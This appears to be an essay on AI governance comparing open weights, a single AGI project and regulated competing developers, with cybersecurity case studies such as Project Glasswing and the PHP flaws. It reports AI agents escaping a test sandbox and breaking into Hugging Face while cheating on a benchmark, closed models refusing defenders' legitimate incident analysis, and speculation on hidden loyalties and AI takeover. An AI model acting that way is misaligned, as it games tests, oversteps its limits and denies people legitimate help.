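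An incident earlier that month is better evidence. OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the records of the attack, citing security concerns, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. This supports openness, but it doesn't show that everyone needed access to those models. Hugging Face needed one model that would do as it asked, and a closed developer could have met that need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, if it had arranged this before the attack.

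### Would openness be safer all round?

If the signatories were right that openness is one of the most important paths to safety, the trade-off might disappear. Their argument for outside review relies on the same arithmetic as the case for centralization. If each reviewer, working independently, has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, five reviewers have about a 5% chance of finding it and 500 have more than a 99% chance. Publishing a model's weights increases both the number of people who might find a flaw and the number who might exploit one, so the effect on safety depends heavily on what happens after somebody finds it.

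People who run ordinary open-source software usually want its flaws fixed, because those flaws could harm them. But if the flaw in an AI model is that someone can strip out its safeguards and get help with a weapon, the person running that copy is the attacker and has no wish to fix it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can change the model for everyone at once, while one that has published them can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

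Having many researchers look for flaws doesn't require publishing the model, either. Five hundred vetted researchers with full access to a closed model would find as many flaws as 500 members of the public with the same skills. Supporters of openness can fairly reply that the company would choose the researchers and could end the arrangement when their findings became embarrassing. That is a good reason to have someone else choose the researchers, but a weaker reason to give the model to people nobody has chosen.

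The signatories discuss cyberattacks at some length but never mention biological weapons. Open models may well help defenders against cyberattacks, though this is unsettled. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for products that a company can recall, but for model weights it would mean acting after dangerous copies had spread. The letter therefore does not resolve the trade-off, because its signatories don't try to show that openness is at least as safe against a biological attack.

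Openness is easier to defend if it excludes the largest models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that the main benefits of open models are privacy, the freedom to adapt them and the certainty that the service won't vanish. People get these benefits only from models small enough to run on their own hardware, so regulators could exempt small models and restrict the largest. This would preserve most of what ordinary users like about open weights, but it would do less for people like Konwinski, who want independent researchers to be able to work at the frontier.

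### One dominant project

The constitutional argument is that a single dominant project would be dangerous whoever ran it. The concern is that one project could reach AGI first and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. One online essay compares this to forging the One Ring, which in *The Lord of the Rings* offers its owner control of the world and corrupts those who use it. The author calls the essay deliberately one-sided, intended to make sure that anyone who chooses a single project has faced up to the costs. The author also allows that such a project may be inevitable or even the best option, since many developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

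One of the harms arises even if the project uses its power only for good. Persuading people and selling them things are legitimate ways to gain influence because people can refuse. A project that becomes able to overpower everyone takes that choice away, and people then live as they do only because it lets them. The essay draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks of freedom as the absence of domination, so that even a slave with a kind master is unfree.

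The author also doubts that the project would keep doing good. In the author's view, people behave fairly well largely because they need, and are influenced by, others with roughly equal power. Absolute power would remove that pressure, and the prospect of it would attract people who want power for its own sake. This is nearly the opposite of the theory that a ruler made secure by a loyal superintelligence would become kinder. Both are guesses, but everyday experience favors the author's. Officials who must answer to voters, courts and newspapers tend to behave better than those who don't, and not because they feel more secure.

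The author thinks an international coalition would be an improvement, but it would still need its citizens' consent, which might be hard to get if AI were advancing very quickly. Having several separate projects would remove quite a lot of the danger, although they might collude, and even three projects would still concentrate a great deal of power. The author is more worried about a single project that licenses many companies to sell its models, like the one Forethought describes, because it could favor some companies or stop issuing licenses. So the constitutional argument strongly supports having more than one project, but those projects wouldn't have to publish their models' weights.

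There is some evidence that other people share this fear. In 2023 Buterin ran nine polls on Twitter. Each asked whether a different company, government or international body should have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI, or whether it should be delayed ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably already distrust central control. The polls also didn't offer wide availability as an option, so they don't show that anybody wanted it.

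Buterin is also not confident that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Trying to preserve that sort of variety within Ethereum made him suspect that the balance is unstable, and he noted that many markets are natural monopolies. An AI system that could improve itself might pull ahead of the others very quickly.

### Defensive, decentralized acceleration

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) tries to make distribution safe by spreading defensive technology first. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choose ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

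Spreading AI and improving defense belong together because Buterin thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, and his favorite example is mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. Spreading AI without improving defense therefore risks either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. Giving one authority control in order to improve defense is also risky, because that authority could be wrong or dangerous. As an example of such an error, Buterin cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air.

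Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, tests the idea against the AI 2027 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI system releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the attacker's technology advances greatly while everyone else's stays roughly where it is. By his rough figures, cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate infection tests that lead people to stay at home by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives 18, and he puts the total at 10 to 20.

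Buterin says this would stop even measles. Without immunity or precautions, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others by the usual estimate, so cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would just about stop it, but a factor of 10 would not. The actual reduction would also depend on how many buildings had the equipment and how many people stayed at home. Still, imperfect defenses can be useful. Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would deter an AI system that already held a powerful position and had something to lose. It would do much less to deter a terrorist who wanted to die with everybody else.

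He has similar hopes for securing software and protecting people from manipulation. Developers could use AI to find bugs in their code before releasing it, and people could run an AI system on their own devices that warns them when a smarter one is manipulating them. He calls this approach "armor the sheep" and prefers it to hunting down all the wolves, which is roughly what Bostrom's preventive policing would do.

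Buterin thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. If the second-best AI is close behind the best, it can help people install the filters and sensors in time. He therefore considers hostility to open source increasingly risky, but he doesn't think openness alone makes it good to speed up frontier AI. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, replies that in this scenario the leading AI systems are allies and would be designing the defenses. They could fail to produce the defenses that would stop them, or produce poor versions. Even thousands of developers might not solve this, since they would all train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

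Defense also takes time and money. Safety benefits people who don't pay for it, so markets tend to supply too little of it. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin hopes that better ways of funding public goods will help. The criticism he found most compelling was that the program might work if the world had fifty years to prepare, but not if it had five.

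His answer is to add two temporary measures. The first is legal liability for the people who use, provide or develop AI, and perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give those owners a strong reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a new permission each week. These bodies could only authorize all the chips or none of them.

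This is surprisingly centralized for a decentralization program, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. But none of them could exempt its friends or its own army, which makes the scheme safer than one that lets a government switch off particular owners' chips. Buterin expects both measures to gain only a little time, because whatever requires a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

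A single weapon with no defense could defeat the whole program. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this objection, and Rob Wiblin put it to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview. If AI is much better at science than people, it will advance many technologies at once, and one that strongly favors attackers could cause human extinction. For example, if AI advanced twenty technologies and each had an independent 5% chance of producing an unstoppable weapon, the chance of at least one such weapon would be 64%.

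Buterin replied that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he doesn't think it's clear that war as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. His argument holds when an attack has to pass through both domains. An AI system that had to hack a laboratory to make a pathogen would fail if the laboratory's computers were secure, but secure computers wouldn't stop a person who already has a laboratory. Buterin admits that his case on biology doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he expects that people could find defenses against them and that neither would give an attacker a sudden, clean victory.

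Nielsen calls the worst case "recipes for ruin", technologies that threaten civilization and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if there are none to discover, but otherwise he considers it a good start that leaves out the central problem. The only sensible protection would then be for nobody to learn the recipe. That would require somebody with the authority to stop the research, and a way to notice when an AI system on a private computer was about to complete it.

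## The case for several competing developers under common rules

A regulator can have the authority to stop dangerous research without building AI itself. Under the intermediate position, a few closed companies would keep competing to train frontier models, and a government would set binding rules for all of them. Supporters hope the companies would watch one another and the rules would stop them from racing or selling dangerous capabilities to terrorists.

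The United States has moved some way toward common rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals now before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

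### Forethought's comparison

Forethought asks whether the United States should merge its AGI projects into one or shut down all but the leader. The analysis, updated in March 2025, compares one project with several on racing, the concentration of power, and information security, meaning how well developers protect their model weights and secrets from theft.

A merger would end racing between American companies, but Forethought doubts this would help much. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulators could slow several companies down without merging them.

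Forethought is more confident that removing competitors would concentrate power, though not about how much. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with competitors. Careful design could offset some of this concentration by letting many companies sell the project's models, but somebody could reverse that policy. Competing developers have a stronger reason to keep selling, since any company that stopped would lose its customers to the others.

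Security is harder to judge. A single project would be better defended but more tempting to thieves, and it might also have more employees for spies to target. For example, the government might merge three laboratories of 100 people each and then expand the combined project to 1,000.

A commenter on Forethought's analysis gives an example that favors merging projects. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of breaking into a lone project. If three projects force them to divide their effort, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but they would still have a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. Their chance against each would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one. One of Forethought's authors replies that security only has to be good enough, and expects the government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard.

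Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. It leans against centralizing because it sees concentrated power as dangerous and expects the benefits to be small. China would probably speed up in response, and regulation could curb much of the racing between American companies, so merging them wouldn't do much to prevent an AI takeover.

Besides the chance that takeover or the spread of dangerous technology outweighs everything else, Forethought lists six ways it could be wrong:

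- Good enough security might be possible for one project but not for several.
- Regulators might fail to curb racing between American companies.
- China might not speed up as much as the United States does.
- Somebody might design a single project that reliably sells its AI and guards against a coup.
- A very good single project might become achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might all be bad.
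- Centralization might be inevitable.

The first two matter most here, because the intermediate position needs both good security and good regulation.

Forethought is not convinced that centralization is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make money. A regulator could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead. It could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Selling weights would limit the leader's power by putting strong models in more hands, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

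Forethought also claims that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between the arrangements. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few people with great influence in government, or an accountable body whose models many companies sell. Several companies could face rules that waste their safety teams' time, or rules that reliably prevent disasters. Forethought would therefore rather improve both than push for either. A commenter adds that this is also more practical, because the president and a few advisers would probably decide whether to centralize, but they would leave the details to officials who are easier to reach.

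This is sensible advice for researchers, but it doesn't help a government choose, because no government can simply pick the good version. Forethought admits that both good versions depend on the US government doing its job well. If it does the job badly, the choice depends on which bad version is easier to correct. Companies under bad rules can still expose one another, and Congress can rewrite the rules. A monopoly that had gained control of the government would be much harder to undo, but so would a loss of control over AI caused by a company that rushed.

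### More chances to fail and to succeed

The same commenter who calculated the odds of theft thinks Forethought missed an important argument for having few projects. As with theft, the risk of building a misaligned system grows with the number of projects. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, each project is another draw that could produce a black ball, here a misaligned system. If each project has an independent 5% risk of losing control, the combined risk is about 10% for two projects and 26% for six, even if nobody races.

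One of the authors replied that one good developer might also save the rest. It might find a way to align AI and share the method, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would make everyone more careful. Having several projects also makes these successes more likely. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets, and later pointed out that customers had kept using models that blatantly lied to them. The author accepted some of this but still thought two projects were probably better than one, though also probably better than six.

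The effect of extra projects depends on whether a solution spreads before someone makes an irreversible mistake. Common rules could help because a regulator could require every company to adopt a method that one of them had discovered, which competition alone wouldn't do.

The commenter says that if one body decides who can train which models, and when, the industry is effectively centralized already. The author disagrees, because the danger they fear comes from one project having sole control of the technology. The author's argument is stronger. A corrupt regulator could ruin one company and favor another, but it would need a company's help to use frontier AI against anyone, while a single national project would already have the AI.

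### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies and spreading their ownership around the world. Private investors and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a company from developing or selling something dangerous. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies or tax away their profits. A company could also put some of its data centers abroad, so that no one government could easily seize them all.

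Bostrom calls his model basically the status quo, or at least something the status quo partly resembles, and says he doesn't hold the view strongly. He wants people to be able to compare it with nationalization, which he thinks would be worse for several reasons. Courts already know how to protect shareholders, while a national AGI project would depend on new institutions just as AI was straining them. Existing companies would resist his model less. Foreign rivals who owned part of an American company would have somewhat less reason to race or sabotage it. The company and the government could each obstruct the other, whereas nationalization would put AGI under the security services.

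Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a government starts with far more force than a company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. A government-led project faces no such domestic check.

Bostrom also argues that his open investment model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in a national project, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership, which is lower but still extremely unequal.

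Owning shares in a company is also different from controlling it. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders owned 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else had one-vote shares, the founders would cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as shares to be widely held, but founders who want to stay in charge have little reason to agree.

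The model also relies on governments keeping their promises. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an online overview, includes the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize an AGI company. Bostrom replies that investors still want US bonds, so they evidently trust the government to keep its commitments. But a government would gain far more by seizing a superintelligence than by defaulting on a bond. His paper offers a stronger safeguard, in which data centers keep running only while enough foreign countries send them signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centers down. An American president would probably oppose this arrangement, which is some evidence that it would constrain the government.

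Wei Dai objects that the model rewards laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone. Bostrom answers that punishing people financially after the fact for following existing incentives might be bad, and that moral condemnation is a better tool.

Bostrom takes no position on how many companies should develop advanced AI. Competition lowers prices and divides power, but it also encourages racing, and if one company declines to sell something harmful, another may sell it instead. Open investment therefore doesn't settle whether there should be one developer or several. In either case, it mainly gives people outside the host country a stake in the result.

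### Splitting training from sales

The split design that Forethought sketched tries to get the benefits of one developer and of many. A commenter on Forethought's analysis set out a fuller version, which works as follows:

1. One project does all the largest pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. No other Western project may increase the effective compute used for this stage. This removes domestic racing and so reduces the risk of loss of control.
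2. The project tests its models for catastrophic risks. It may do the further training that these tests need, and it may build AI agents that do AI research. The tests guard against both misuse and loss of control.
3. The project may do nothing else. It can't sell products, lobby politicians or try to shape public opinion, and outsiders monitor it closely. These limits address power concentration.
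4. More than five companies adapt the models, build products and sell access to them. They also test for dangers in particular uses, which helps against misuse. Competition between them keeps prices down and gives the rest of the world good AI, which again limits the concentration of power.

The parts of this design partly conflict. Giving the companies the weights creates at least six more targets for thieves. Letting them only adapt the models on the project's own servers keeps the weights safer but makes the companies depend on the project for everything. The design also does nothing about racing with other countries.

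The project's biggest weakness is its permission to build AI research agents. It needs them to improve its models, but they would also give it the best AI researchers in the world before anyone outside had access to them. If the project decided to stop obeying its limits, the first sign might be a delay, which it would explain by saying that the latest model needed more testing. Unless monitors could inspect the model themselves, they wouldn't know whether the project was being careful or keeping the model for itself. If the project had built a secret loyalty into an earlier model, every company's products might have inherited it.

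The companies would still have customers, money, slightly older models and engineers who could raise the alarm, which is a real advantage over a project that sells everything itself. But they couldn't quickly replace the project, because after a few years not many of their staff would have recently trained a frontier model from scratch. The government could step in if it wanted to and the project hadn't become too powerful to stop.

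A second licensed project would make disobedience less dangerous, but the two projects would race to some extent. Forethought also mentions an arrangement in which several developers continue to train models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. If that body failed, several organizations would still know how to build frontier AI and how to recognize problems in another organization's systems. This arrangement seems safer than the split design against a power grab, but it needs a regulator strong enough to hold back several companies that want to move faster.

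### Anthropic's position

Anthropic defends a version of the intermediate position. On July 27, 2026, after the company declined to sign the open-weights letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Officials were considering whether to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought such a restriction would target the wrong users, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

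His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models. He proposes three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
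- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Less capable models, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt from testing. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would be in danger too.

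The first two measures would make it harder for developers elsewhere to catch up, and the third would put every frontier developer under the same rules. Together they would leave several American companies competing with one another.

The testing rule could restrict open models more than Amodei's denial suggests. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters and monitor its users. Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that nobody can yet enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after its release. A strict test would therefore probably keep the most capable open models off the market, even without a law banning open models as a category. Amodei mentions new training methods that might make open models safer, and would use test results to determine which models can be released. That is reasonable if the biological risk is real, but users of open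 models would be right to see it as a possible limit on which models they can get.

These policies would also benefit Anthropic's business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules on distillation protect its models from cheap imitation, and a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture". Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but says this was never his aim.

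Some of Anthropic's choices are costly. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic's endorsement is some evidence of sincerity, but it is limited because a rule that costs Anthropic money may put a smaller competitor out of business.

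### Collusion, capture and merger with the state

Several regulated companies give thieves more targets than a single project would, and make it more likely that somebody cuts corners. They also leave most people more dependent on a few suppliers than open weights would. This middle option therefore carries both kinds of risk, each to a lesser degree. It may still be a good compromise, because the risks don't have to change at the same rate as developers are added. A second developer has the skill and motive to expose problems at the first, and is only one more organization to vet. A tenth adds much less scrutiny. The compromise depends on the companies staying independent of one another, and on the companies and the government staying independent of each other.

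Companies that meet to discuss safety can also use the meetings to avoid competing. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of several rivals publicly agreed. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that within a week four paying subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and said officials needn't attend them. It would be better if officials did attend and published what the companies agreed, because outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a pause to protect profits.

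Companies might all keep their best AI to themselves without even discussing it. A commenter on Forethought's analysis imagines that it costs $10 million to start selling access to a new model, and that a lone seller would earn $100 million. If several companies sold access, competition would drive their profits to nothing and each would lose its $10 million, so they might all choose not to sell. Forethought doubts this, because any company could decide to sell anyway and all of them need revenue eventually. The worry becomes more serious if a company can gain more by using its best AI than by selling it. It could then get its revenue from selling weaker models.

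Regulatory capture is already a problem because regulators know much less than the companies. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail as long as most of the expertise stays inside the laboratories. Outside evaluators don't solve this, because developers decide what the evaluators can see and how much they can publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists, to do their own frontier research and advise policymakers independently.

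The current American arrangement is far from that. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitment as self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators wouldn't have that incentive, although some might hope to work for the companies later.

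The companies could also become, in effect, part of the state. Bostrom compares them to defense contractors, whose main customer is the US government. The government also decides who gets security clearances, puts its own staff in the contractors' factories and can force them to fill its orders first. He expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so officials might have to work inside an AGI company or oversee it continuously. That would help them notice danger but also make them partners in whatever the company was doing.

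The US government can already stop a developer. In June, Asawa and Gonzalez cited a government directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is more reassuring to people who fear an uncontrollable company than to people who fear the government. An administration that wanted to use AI against its opponents would need only one willing supplier. The other companies could warn the public and sell comparable AI to everyone else, unless the administration threatened to revoke their licenses.

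## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

If companies sell comparable AI to everyone, their customers will include both criminals and the people they attack. Whether wide access makes people safer then depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. The balance may differ by field, depending on how fast defenders can act, who pays for the defense and whether attackers need anything besides knowledge.

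A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, although their owners may take years to install it. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured, delivered and injected.

The people who could prevent an attack often aren't the ones who suffer from it. The owner of an old, insecure router may never notice that hackers are using it to attack a hospital. Better AI won't help the hospital much if the router's owner has no reason to use that AI to secure the router.

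Scarce materials limit attackers even when they know what to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. An AI model can't supply the uranium. But a hacker needs little more than a computer. Biological attacks fall somewhere between the two, and people disagree about where.

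### Why AI may favor defenders in cybersecurity

Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, expects AI to end up helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. He argues that software is insecure now because companies have a direct incentive to add features but a weaker one to fix flaws. A flaw costs a company nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then the cost often falls on somebody else. A rare exception is Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX, which is nearly free of bugs. Knuth froze its features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since. If AI makes programming very cheap, other developers won't have to choose between features and fixes. In the longer run, AI might also help prove mathematically that widely used programs do what they should.

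Many institutions are insecure because nobody has time for the tedious work of installing every update, checking every setting and watching the network around the clock. A hospital or city hall may be unable to afford staff for this, but AI agents could do it for them. AI systems and people can both be tricked, but they tend to fall for different tricks, so the two together could be harder to fool than either alone.

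Barak also argues more generally that if more computing power produces more intelligence, and well-intentioned people have most of the computing power, they should be able to outthink attackers in many fields. This is most convincing where defenders lack intelligence rather than physical resources. More intelligence would help a company search its code for flaws, but it wouldn't replace a million old routers or build a vaccine factory.

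Defenders may also benefit because people using the same model tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 95 of them. If the developer runs the model first and fixes all 95, an attacker with the same model finds none of the remaining five. If the attacker instead had a 95% chance of finding each flaw, independent of what the developer had found, they would probably find at least four of the five.

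When both sides have similar tools, defenders gain a lot from searching code for vulnerabilities before attackers do. They lose this advantage if attackers get a better model before anyone has checked the code again, or if nobody fixes the vulnerabilities found in the first search.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. A May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project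 later expanded to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw to make a program misbehave. An attacker needs to do both. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

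Mythos was less clearly a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use, so the organizations may have found more partly because they searched more. Epoch also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos found one real vulnerability in curl, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

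If Epoch is right, models already on sale could do much of the defenders' work, while Anthropic was withholding the skill that attackers lacked most. That skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. Epoch thinks this is partly why Mythos produced fewer false alarms for some other users. Still, attackers' and defenders' partly different needs suggest that companies could distribute bug-finding widely while delaying the models that are best at exploitation.

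The biggest obstacle turned out to be repair. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May 22 its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Human experts had assessed | 1,752 |
| Experts had confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

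The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to see before experts had checked them. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers still had most of the customary 90 days to respond, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also described a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

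The shortage persisted. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. The ledger marked 202 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings as fixed. A separate dashboard gave 421, which is still less than 2%. Many of the rest may be minor or mistaken. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, whose company sells vulnerability data, still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

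The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic sells the model it is describing. But the evidence that Mythos was dangerous comes mainly from its ability to exploit vulnerabilities, which Schneier's doubts don't address.

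### The PHP patches

Defenders found two of the year's most serious software flaws without a restricted model. Both were in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and could let an attacker run code on almost any server that used it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team independently found the flaws a few weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI.

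In this case, people with similar tools found the same thing, which is reassuring only because they were defenders. Calif used generally available models with no special tooling and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. A criminal who knew PHP equally well could presumably have made the same discovery.

Defenders then lost part of their lead. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the planned announcement. European and British cyber agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and websites went offline before PHP released its patches on October 21. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier.

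The known damage was small. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of a breach. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and the published exploits apparently didn't work. The security firms Calif and Trail of Bits seemed to have working exploits but hadn't released them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit in its headline as ravaging servers, which doesn't fit what Sanabria had seen.

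By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of known breaches can't settle this, because the rush to patch may have prevented them.

Ferreira also reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. If so, better discovery tools solved only part of the problem, because someone also had to recognize the danger and fix the bug. Many important open-source projects have few people to do that work. *Patch the Planet* describes an OpenAI program for such projects, in which security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help write and test patches. The program shifts some of the cost to a company that can afford it, but only for as long as that company is willing to pay.

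A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can reveal the flaw to everyone else. WordPress, the website-building software, released an emergency patch on July 17, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Few organizations without automatic updates can respond that fast. PHP also runs on old routers and office equipment that may never get an update, though Sanabria considers these devices low-risk if they aren't exposed to untrusted networks.

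### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked it between July 9 and 13. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the program Artifactory. They then took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face concluded that AI agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

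Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that closed models blocked its defenders and that they used an open model instead. The company first sent the attack records to frontier models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards rejected the records, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

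Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Hugging Face used the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or keys left its systems. Forlini identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they refused "a large part" of the work, so they may have done some of it.

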